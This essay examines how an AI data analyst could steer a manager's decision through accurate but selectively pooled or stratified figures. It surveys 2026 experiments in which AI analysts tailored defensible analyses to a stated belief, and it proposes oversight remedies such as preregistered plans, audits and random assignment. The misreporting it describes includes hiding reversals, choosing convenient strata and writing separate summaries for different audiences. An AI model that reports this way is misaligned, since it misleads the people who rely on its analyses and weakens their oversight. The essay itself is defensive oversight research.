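An AI analyst could break the data down by a variable that makes no difference to the comparison. Suppose that each system did half of its tasks in each of two months, and that the new system made 10 errors in the first month and 9 in the second, while the old one made 33 and 32. If the manager asked whether the result held up when the data were broken down, the analyst could truthfully reply that the new system had done better in both months, but the manager would learn nothing about the effect of task difficulty.

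Where the analyst draws the boundaries between strata can matter as much as which variable defines them. Suppose the logs record three levels of difficulty, and the analyst's first table combined the top two.

| | New system | Old system |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9/900 = 1.0% | 1/200 = 0.5% |
| Difficult | 8/90 = 8.9% | 49/700 = 7.0% |
| Extreme | 2/10 = 20.0% | 15/100 = 15.0% |

The old system did better at every level. But if the analyst combines the lower two levels, the new system's error rate in the combined stratum is 1.7% (17 of 990) and the old system's is 5.6% (50 of 900). The analyst can then report that the new system is safer on all but the most extreme tasks. The combined stratum has the same problem as the pooled figures, since most of the new system's tasks in it were routine and most of the old system's were difficult. Morris ran into this problem with the Israeli data,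 where dividing people into two age groups was not enough.

With the original boundary, the reference mix affects only the size of the gap. The old system leads by 0.65 points with the new system's mix of tasks and by 1.7 points with its own. With the other boundary, the new system has the lower standardised rate unless extreme tasks make up more than 43% of the reference mix.

Ten recorded variables, each with three defensible boundaries and three possible reference mixes, give 90 standardised comparisons. An AI analyst could calculate them all in seconds, and programs like Yang and colleagues' can already search millions of records for reversals.

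### Why checking the numbers does not help

An auditor who recalculated the 1.9% and 6.5% from the logs, reran the analyst's code, or looked for invented cases would find both figures correct. These checks compare each figure with the data behind it. Any mistake here would come when the manager uses the figures to make a decision. To find it, the auditor would have to compare the report with figures the analyst left out, and there may be a great many of those.

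An analyst could produce such a report without any plan to mislead. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, so the models learn to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. If raters prefer short summaries with one clear figure, a model may learn to report pooled figures. If they also like to hear that a new product works, it may learn to pool when that favours the product and to stratify when it doesn't. Raters who check the facts will not correct this habit, because both sets of figures are accurate. The manager would receive the same report whether the analyst wanted the new system approved or had only learned what managers like to read.

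### Persuasion by choice of model

Economists have studied persuaders who cannot change the data but can choose how other people interpret it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to estimate the sixth's chance of success, and starts by treating every probability as equally likely. If all the start-ups had the same chance, the estimate is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three count, which raises the estimate to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

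In the example the first model is true, but the false one fits better. The probability of the observed failures and successes is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{60} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{12}$$

under the true and the false model, respectively. An investor who adopts whichever model makes the data more likely will believe the entrepreneur. This is close to a choice of level, since the entrepreneur divides the record into two strata and asks the investor to ignore one.

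Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that persuaders face a trade-off, because a model that fits very well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data give people little reason to change their minds. False models persuade best when the true model fits poorly, as it often does when the data are very random. More data may not help the audience, because a longer record gives persuaders more points at which to claim that things changed. Persuaders also do better if they can send each listener a private message. An AI analyst could easily do that, for example by writing one summary for a company's safety team and another for its sales team.

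These results assume that people judge the models they hear but do not invent their own, and that they ignore the persuader's interests and freedom to choose a model after seeing the data. Some managers are more suspicious, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results change little when listeners hold biased persuaders to a stricter standard of fit. In the case of the two AI systems, fit would not help the manager, because a confounder and a mediator can explain the counts equally well.

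Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, ask how large a false correlation an analyst can produce from true data. In their example, a drug company wants to show that a higher dose goes with better ten-year survival, which it cannot yet measure. It picks a biomarker, multiplies the biomarker's correlation with dose by its correlation with survival, and presents the product as the correlation between dose and survival. This is valid only if the biomarker accounts for the whole connection between dose and survival. Even if the two are uncorrelated, a well-chosen biomarker can make the product 0.5.

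Longer chains of variables can produce larger errors. If the true correlation is $r$ and the model contains $n$ variables, the largest correlation the analyst can report is

$$\left(\cos\frac{\arccos r}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}$$

| Variables in the model | True correlation 0 | True correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

A single extra variable can turn a clearly negative correlation into a positive one, and with enough variables the analyst can bring the reported correlation as close to 1 as they like. These results assume an unlimited sample, so none of them is due to chance.

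These are upper limits, and an analyst can reach them only if suitable variables exist. Eliaz and colleagues tried the three-variable version on World Health Organization data. Across countries, urban population and liver cancer deaths among men have a correlation of 0.05, but routing the calculation through coal consumption raises it to 0.43. The false correlations they could produce were modest with ten candidate variables but approached 0.5 with hundreds.

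Eliaz and colleagues require the analyst's model to give the correct mean and variance for every variable, because a lay audience can check those but not the correlations between them. Checking each variable separately therefore doesn't reveal the false correlation, much as checking each rate reveals no error in the reports on the two AI systems. The audience could uncover the trick by asking for the direct correlation, but only if somebody has measured it.

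An analyst could also use a single regression equation and choose what to control for. This can make two unrelated variables appear to have a correlation of up to 0.71. The added control may be a variable that the treatment affects, which economists call a bad control. Stratifying by a mediator or a collider is the same kind of mistake. However, the single-equation method distorts the variance of the outcome, so it would fail the check that the longer chains pass.

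*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) describes a situation closer to an AI analyst's, because the persuader chooses which variables the audience learns about, and the audience then sees the true relationships among them. A naive listener accepts any causal story that fits, so the persuader can present any correlation as an effect without revealing anything else. A sophisticated listener accepts a story only if the data rule out every alternative. This listener is harder to persuade, and nobody can convince them that causation runs opposite to its true direction.

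Even sophisticated listeners can mistake confounding for an effect. Suppose that an MBA has no effect on earnings, and that the two are correlated only because ability and social skills influence both. A business school tells an employee about one more variable, work experience, which does raise earnings. Experience and having an MBA are unrelated overall but associated among people with the same earnings. Only one causal diagram linking just these three variables fits that pattern, and in it both the MBA and experience affect earnings, so the employee concludes that the MBA raises earnings.

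Correcting the employee takes more effort. If the employer points out the role of ability, education and earnings are still correlated among people of equal ability, because social skills affect both. To show that the degree has no effect, the employer has to point out every common cause. Correcting the manager who is comparing two AI systems is slightly easier, since dividing the tasks by difficulty is enough to cast doubt on the pooled comparison. Proving that the old system was safer would require ruling out other confounders too.

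### What AI analysts have done

Several experiments from 2026 gave AI analysts a dataset and a reason to prefer one conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested analysts on four questions that researchers disagree about, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each analyst a short statement of belief for or against the claim and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each analyst then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report.

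On the immigration question, the analysts' conclusions tended to match the beliefs they had been given. The gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues randomly shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real effect. The two sides began with nearly identical results, which diverged as the analysts saw the results of each round. The analysts then widened the gap by choosing to report a model that favored their side. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

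The analysts could choose the level of analysis by pooling all the countries or by adding country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country only with itself over time. Among 4,392 immigration analyses that passed review, pooling multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 1.4 and fixed effects multiplied them by 0.75. An analyst with a pro-immigration belief saw slightly negative effects in the pooled data, blamed differences between countries, and added fixed effects. An analyst with the opposite belief saw much the same numbers and took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare.

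Both responses are defensible, which makes such choices hard to police. Yet the pro-immigration analyst's switch was a poor way to get a positive result, since fixed effects tended to produce negative ones. The measure of immigration mattered far more. Using the number of new arrivals multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 5.3, whereas using the number of immigrants already in the country multiplied them by 0.11. Analysts with pro-immigration beliefs used the first measure more often and the second less often than their opponents did.

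An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final reports from the four questions. Forty of the reports also went to three human reviewers each, all with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field, and a majority passed 31. The human reviewers often disagreed, so the figure of 31 is rough. They saw a description of the chosen analysis but not the 99 analyses that the analyst had not chosen.

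Other experiments found that a stated belief had much less influence. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the same immigration question 20 times each under every set of instructions. Telling the programs that they believed immigration reduced support for social policies did not noticeably change their average estimates or conclusions.

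Alizadeh and colleagues then told Claude Code and Codex to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 5 of 20, up from 3. Claude Code's estimates had hardly changed, and it mostly reached its new conclusions by leaving out any rule for what would count as support. The programs also changed how often they adjusted for differences between countries and years. Claude Code's use of this adjustment fell from 67% to 45% of its models, while Codex's rose from 36% to 56%. The change in adjustment therefore did not cause the change in Claude Code's conclusions.

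Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared nearly 5,000 runs by AI analysts on three datasets. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged a search for supporting results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions, but the prompts still influenced the results of the runs that passed. In a task using election surveys, the analysts differed over whether to pool the survey years.

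It is not clear why a stated belief affected Miao and colleagues' analysts so much more than Alizadeh and colleagues'. Miao and colleagues' analysts may have had more chances to act on it, since they saw each round's results before planning the next and reported only one statistical model. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide any bias in choosing among them. The experiments also used different AI models.

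None of these studies directly tests how an AI analyst chooses the level of aggregation. A direct test would give the analyst data with a known reversal and a reason to favour one side, then record which figures it reported. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes some of these elements. In one item, a university department admits a smaller share of applicants than another overall but a larger share of both science and humanities applicants. Some of its other prompts put social pressure on the model. But the admissions item tests whether a model recognises that a pooled figure is misleading when asked about fairness, not whether it would report the stratified figures without being asked. The evidence so far shows that AI analysts can tailor defensible analyses to a preferred conclusion, and that they vary the level of aggregation among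 other things, but how often they would exploit a reversal is unknown.

### Published scores and the harms they can hide

Many published safety scores cannot contain a reversal, because every model faces the same scenarios equally often. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) measured how often 19 models gave in to simulated patients who used five persuasion tactics. Each model faced each tactic 15 times, so the overall rate for every tactic covers 285 conversations with the same mix of models. The rates ranged only from 35.1% to 39.3%, and none of the differences between them could be reversed in every model.

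This protection lasts only while the numbers of runs stay equal. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the auditor rejected between 3% and 84% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Someone who pooled the remaining runs without correcting for this would be comparing prompts with different mixes of models. The logs of systems in everyday use lack this protection from the start, because staff or software decide which system gets which task.

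A pooled score can also hide harm when the groups are the same size. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to avoid gender bias and tested them on questions about nine characteristics, such as age and religion. Half of the questions for each characteristic were ambiguous, so the right answer was that nobody could tell. The other half contained enough information to answer. Pooled accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models, but for physical appearance it hid a large change for the worse.

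| | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% to 77.8% | 47.3% to 72.5% | 68.7% to 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% to 43.3% | 68.0% to 88.2% | 62.8% to 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% to 85.7% | 66.9% to 75.6% | 77.5% to 80.7% |

After the training, all three models were more likely to single out a person because of their appearance when the question gave no grounds for it. Paraschou and colleagues' tables include an impossible *p*-value of 1.611, which is reason for some caution about their significance tests. Still, Llama's accuracy fell by 14 points on 788 ambiguous questions, which is too much to attribute to chance.

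Accuracy rose on the clear questions, so this isn't a reversal, although Paraschou and colleagues call it Simpson's paradox. The pooled result depends on the benchmark designers' choice to make half of the questions ambiguous. If more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous, Llama's pooled accuracy on appearance would have fallen. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. A developer who reported the pooled scores would be telling the truth about the benchmark, but users who mostly asked ambiguous questions would be worse off.

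### How much room the analyst has

The invented trial is arguably too convenient. By Schield's version of Cornfield's condition, difficulty could reverse the systems' 4.6-point gap only if their shares of hard tasks differed by at least 63 points, and in the example they differ by 70. Anyone who worked with the two systems would probably notice that one was getting nearly all the hard tasks. A manager could also expose the problem by asking for the error rates by difficulty. Those four fractions would be enough to show it, and an analyst that had left them out would have to explain why.

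The objection is fair, but it is weaker when the gap is small, as it often is between two competent systems. A difference of a few points in the share of hard tasks could then account for the lead, and nobody would notice it without looking at the logs. Asking for the table also works only if the manager thinks of difficulty and the analyst divides the tasks sensibly. The analyst could respond with the version that counts only extreme tasks as hard, and the manager would then see the new system ahead in a stratum that contains 1,890 of the 2,000 tasks.

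## What would limit the analyst's choice

A rule could forbid the analyst from counting only extreme tasks as hard in a table when asked for error rates by difficulty. But it might push the analyst towards another choice that the rule does not cover.

### Publishing the counts

The simplest rule is that every pooled figure must come with the counts for each stratum. For the two AI systems, the report would give 9/900 and 10/100 for the new one and 1/200 and 64/800 for the old one, beside the pooled rates of 1.9% and 6.5%. The manager could then compare the systems on each kind of task, see which rates are based on only a few errors, and standardise the rates to any mix of tasks.

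Privacy rules can stop the analyst from publishing stratified figures when counts are small. Suppose the tasks come from the company's own employees, and a rule hides any count from one to four so that nobody can work out whose task went wrong. The rule hides the old system's single error on a routine task. A reader could recover that count by subtracting the 64 other errors from the total of 65, so the analyst has to hide the 64 too, which leaves only the old system's pooled rate. Printing a standardised rate instead would reveal the hidden counts, because only one pair of counts adds up to 65 and gives a rate of 3.9% with the combined mix of tasks. An analyst that preferred the pooled figures could therefore leave out the strata and cite a reasonable rule. The manager's best response is to ask for the full table in confidence.

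The number of tables is a bigger problem. Three levels of difficulty, five departments and twelve weeks make 180 strata, and each system has fewer than six tasks in the average stratum. The two systems have 360 cells between them, and the trial's 84 errors would leave at least 276 of those with no errors. Somebody has to decide which tables are worth printing, and if the analyst does, it still chooses the third variable even though it no longer chooses between pooled and stratified figures.

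### Fixing the comparison in advance

The manager can take over that choice by making it before seeing any results. The instructions might be:

> If one system handles all of next month's tasks, how many serious errors should we expect? The analyst divides the tasks into the three difficulty levels that staff assigned on arrival and weights each level by its share of last quarter's tasks.

This leaves the analyst with one comparison instead of a choice among dozens. It also rules out difficulty labels that the new system could have changed.

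An AI analyst often has the logs before anyone asks it a question. If the manager then asks it to propose a plan, it can propose one that gives the result it prefers. The manager can prevent this by withholding the error records until the plan is final.

A fixed plan can leave out a variable that nobody foresaw would matter. Suppose that halfway through the trial the company starts accepting tasks in Spanish, which both systems handle badly, and staff send them all to the old one. An analyst that followed the plan would make the old system look worse than it is, and could truthfully say that it had done as instructed. But if the analyst may add variables, it could choose only those that help its case. A reasonable compromise is to allow unplanned comparisons, as long as the analyst reports them separately from the planned one and lists every variable it tried.

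### What regulators and statistics offices require

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because the company that tests a medicine holds the patients' records and has an interest in the result. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019), a company that reports a result for one subgroup should also report it for the patients outside it. The company should give estimates with confidence intervals and, for a characteristic such as age, show how the effect changes across the whole range.

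In the AI trial, an analyst that called the new system safer on all but the most extreme tasks would have to add that it failed on 2 of 10 extreme tasks, compared with 15 of 100 for the old system. This disclosure would help the manager, but it would not reveal that the other stratum combined routine tasks with difficult ones.

The European Medicines Agency also addresses variables that a plan left out. It does not count listing a characteristic for later analysis as predicting that it will matter. A company cannot dismiss a worrying result because nobody predicted it, since that would give companies a reason to leave awkward subgroups out of their plans. The agency asks assessors to consider whether the difference is biologically plausible and whether it appears in other trials. A manager who learned about the Spanish tasks could similarly ask whether language plausibly affects errors and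 check next month's logs for the same difference.

The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), which is not legally binding, recommends that companies specify their method of adjustment in detail before anyone sees how the treatments compare. It also recommends that they state whether they are estimating the effect among similar patients or in the population as a whole. In the FDA's hypothetical example, the odds ratio is 8.0 in both subgroups but 4.8 in the whole population.

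Both agencies advise against using measurements taken after treatment began to stratify or adjust results, because the treatment may have affected those measurements. An analyst who followed this advice would not use difficulty labels recorded after the new system had prepared its tasks.

The FDA accepts an unadjusted comparison as the main result of a trial only if the trial assigns patients at random. If staff chose which tasks went to which system, the company could not cite this guidance to defend the pooled error rates.

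Statistics offices have to choose a reference mix of ages whenever they compare death rates. Britain's ONS has used the same European standard population since 2013 and knows of no plans to update it. This hypothetical population has the same age distribution for men and women, which ONS says allows valid comparisons between the sexes, between countries and over time.

For more than half a century, American statisticians age-adjusted death rates to the 1940 population. When they switched to the population projected for 2000, the ratio of Black to white death rates fell from 1.6 to 1.4, because the new standard gives more weight to older people, among whom the gap is smaller. A report from the CDC, the US public health agency, calls the choice of standard "largely arbitrary". Keeping the same standard for decades at least prevents anyone from choosing it to suit one year's results.

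### Stating the causal diagram

A plan says what to compare, but it may not explain why. The manager could also require the analyst to draw its causal diagram and name the arrow on which its conclusion depends:

> I recommend the old system. This assumes that staff looked at a task's difficulty before choosing a system. If the new system changed the difficulty recorded in the log, the pooled figures are right and the new system is safer.

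A manager can act on this without having heard of the back-door criterion. Staff can say how they assigned the tasks, and timestamps may show whether the log recorded a task's difficulty before or after a system started work on it.

Sometimes both arrows are real. Suppose staff did send most hard tasks to the old system, but the new one also simplified a few of its own before the log recorded their difficulty. If 29 of the 900 tasks logged as routine were hard on arrival, and 1% of them went wrong, like the rest, the new system's error rate on hard tasks would be

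$$\frac{10 + 0.01 \times 29}{100 + 29} \approx 7.98\%$$

The old system's rate is 8%, so it would no longer lead on hard tasks. An analyst could correctly identify the more important causal arrow and still reach the wrong conclusion by leaving out a weaker one.

People may also disagree about the diagram. The staff might say they chose by difficulty, while the new system's supplier insists that its preparation explains the labels. Stating the diagram does not settle the disagreement, but it shows the manager what to investigate. It protects less against an analyst who leaves out a variable, like the business school in Burkovskaya and Starkov's example, which never mentioned ability.

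### Automated audits

A program could check every comparison for a possible reversal before the manager sees it. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu, 2018) describes HypDB, an early system of this kind. HypDB takes an ordinary database query, such as one for each airline's average delay, and treats it as a question about cause and effect.

HypDB searches the other columns for variables that influence which option a case gets, and tests whether their distribution differs between the groups. It ranks them by how much of the imbalance each accounts for, then rewrites the query to use the adjustment formula, leaving out any stratum that contains only one option.

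If two unrelated variables both influence the choice of option, the choice is a collider, and the two variables become associated among cases with the same option. HypDB looks for this pattern to distinguish causes of the choice from its effects.

The same idea could help the manager. Suppose two staff members each assign 1,000 similar tasks, and one sends 60% of them to the new system while the other sends 40%. If they choose by difficulty, the log should contain about 450 tasks labelled hard for each person. If the new system changes the labels, there should be about 380 for the person who used it more and 520 for the other. An extra column recording who assigned each task can therefore separate two explanations that fit the original table equally well, provided the two people received similar tasks.

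Without such a column, HypDB cannot distinguish between the explanations. When it finds only one cause of the choice, it adjusts for every variable closely tied to the choice, apart from the outcome. If the log contains only the system, the difficulty and the errors, it divides the figures by difficulty. The old system's error rate would then be 1.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 4.0, and the manager would see no significant difference. Salimi and colleagues regard such a finding as reliable if there are enough data and their assumptions about causes hold. But if difficulty is a mediator, the new system is 4.6 points better, and adjusting for difficulty removes that advantage from the comparison.

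Salimi and colleagues tested HypDB on U.S. flight records. At four airports taken together, American Airlines had fewer delays than United, but it had more delays at each airport. They then generated 1,000 random queries comparing two airlines and adjusted each for airport, month, day and day of the week. Adjustment changed which airline looked better in 20% of cases. More than 10% of the queries that had shown a significant difference no longer did after adjustment. These changes are in the adjusted average, so the direction need not reverse in every stratum. They chose the four variables themselves, so the experiment with random queries tested the adjustment and not HypDB's ability to find the right variables.

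An audit can also expose problems with the data. In a well-known set of US census records, 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes. After HypDB's adjustment, the figures were 25% and 23%. Marital status accounted for most of the imbalance, which led Salimi and colleagues to notice that the recorded income could be a whole household's. They concluded that nobody should use these records to investigate sex discrimination.

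Automating the analysis leaves some of the analyst's choices to the programmer. HypDB's formula for a direct effect uses the mix of one of the two groups, and the programmer chooses which one. On the Berkeley admissions data, HypDB put women ahead by 32% to 27%, but that lead depends heavily on which group's mix is used.

Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, offer a tool for people with no training in causal inference. It repeatedly divides the data by whichever variable and boundary make the two groups most alike within each part. Then it looks inside each part for smaller groups that would do better with opposite options. To measure how different two groups are, it compares the average similarity of cases within each group to the average similarity of cases from different groups:

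$$D = \bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{BB} - 2\bar{k}_{AB}$$

Suppose two tasks have a similarity of 1 if they are equally difficult and 0 otherwise. For the two AI systems, *D* is then 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.98. It falls to zero once the tasks are divided by difficulty, so the program would divide them that way and present the stratified figures as more reliable, even if the new system had changed the labels. Teng and Lin say that users must supply suitable variables and that colliders are outside the method's scope, but recognising an unsuitable variable takes training that their users lack.

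In simulations with 2,000 cases each, the program produced fewer and better-balanced subgroups than other methods, although one of them estimated effects more accurately. Teng and Lin also altered records of American voters so that four variables affected either who received a letter or how people responded to it. The program found all four variables when these effects were medium or strong.

Teng and Lin then applied the program to a job-training scheme from the 1970s, comparing 185 participants with 429 other people. On a transformed scale, the scheme's overall effect on earnings was −0.14, but its effects in the three subgroups the program found were 1.18, 0.88 and 0.23. Every confidence interval includes zero, and one subgroup contains only 29 participants, so the evidence is weaker than Teng and Lin's conclusion that the scheme seems to have helped all three. Weighting the three effects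 by their precision gives an average of 0.81, with an interval from −0.05 to 1.67. Teng and Lin also warn that a slight change in the data can produce a different tree.

False alarms are likely to be the main practical problem. If a company made 50 comparisons a week and a fifth of them changed direction, as in the flight experiment, the manager would get ten warnings a week. Searching every subgroup would add many more. Yang and colleagues found that between 20% and 48% of the reversals in their real datasets were redundant. People who get that many warnings will probably stop reading them. The audit could report only changes large enough to affect the decision, and only for variables that somebody has confirmed came before the choice of option. Both filters need human judgement, so whoever sets them gains some of the freedom the analyst lost to the audit.

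### A second analyst with the opposite brief

The manager could give a second AI analyst the same logs and tell it to argue against the first one's recommendation. Miao and colleagues' analysts cost less than two dollars a run, so this need not be expensive. One analyst would point to the new system's much lower pooled error rate, and the other to its higher error rates on both routine and hard tasks. The manager would at least learn that it matters whether the error rates are pooled or split by task difficulty.

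It is less clear that the manager could pick the better argument. The individual readers in Ermark and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at choosing between two conflicting articles, even though they had been told the causes. The manager's task looks harder, because each analyst would supply its own causal story and nobody would tell the manager which was correct.

The exchange would be more useful if each analyst had to name a record that could prove its explanation wrong. An analyst that said staff had chosen by difficulty would have to predict that the two people who assigned tasks had similar shares of hard ones. The manager could then check the log instead of judging which explanation sounded better.

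A second analyst can also mislead. Its brief requires it to object even when the first report is right, and with dozens of columns it can often find a way to split the data that makes a sound comparison look weaker. Both analysts would miss a variable that nobody recorded. If they run on the same model, they may share other blind spots.

### Assigning tasks at random or running both systems

The company could avoid much of the argument by assigning each task to a system at random. The pooled comparison would then be fair, apart from chance differences, regardless of the difficulty labels.

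A fairly small trial could show whether the new system's lead of 4.6 points is real or came from easier tasks. Suppose each system receives 300 tasks at random from the usual mix. If the lead is real, the new system should make about 6 serious errors and the old one about 20, and the trial has about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the lead came from easier tasks, the new system should make about 15 and the old one about 12. Confirming that the old system is better by only 1.2 points would take about 4,800 tasks per system, but the manager may not need that confirmation before deciding against an expensive switch.

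Alternatively, both systems could attempt every task, with staff using only one of the results. Both systems would then have the same mix of tasks, as measured by any characteristic fixed before they started. This works for drafting a report, but not for sending a payment, which the company can do only once. Simulating the payment is possible, but a simulated payment may not go wrong in the same ways as a real one.

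Under either design, an analyst could still choose to divide the results by labels that a system had changed, or to drop tasks that the system had marked invalid. Staff might also refuse to give hard tasks to a system they did not trust, and they could be right to do so. A trial limited to routine tasks would be fair, but the manager would still not know how the systems perform on hard ones.

### What the overseer needs to know

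The remedies demand different kinds of knowledge from the manager.

| Remedy | What the manager needs to know | What the analyst may still control |
|---|---|---|
| Stratum counts | Which characteristics matter | The third variable and its boundaries |
| Plan fixed in advance | The decision, the likely third variables and the expected mix | Whether to mention anything unexpected |
| Causal diagram | How staff assigned and logged the tasks | Which variables appear in the diagram |
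| Automated audit | Which flagged variables came before the choice of system | Which columns the audit covers |
| Opposing analyst | How to test rival causal stories | Which arguments to make |
| Random assignment | That chance really decided, and that the tasks are typical | Which tasks to exclude |

Publishing counts takes little effort, but it helps least when the manager does not know what to look for. An audit can turn up variables the manager had not thought of, but it does not show whether they are confounders or mediators. A causal diagram shows which each variable is assumed to be, and somebody who knows how the work is done can check that assumption. The three measures therefore complement one another, whereas a second audit would mostly produce more warnings.

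Random assignment requires the least knowledge of causes, so it is the best choice when the company can still run a trial. If the trial is over, the manager should ask the staff, not the analyst, how they decided which tasks went to which system.
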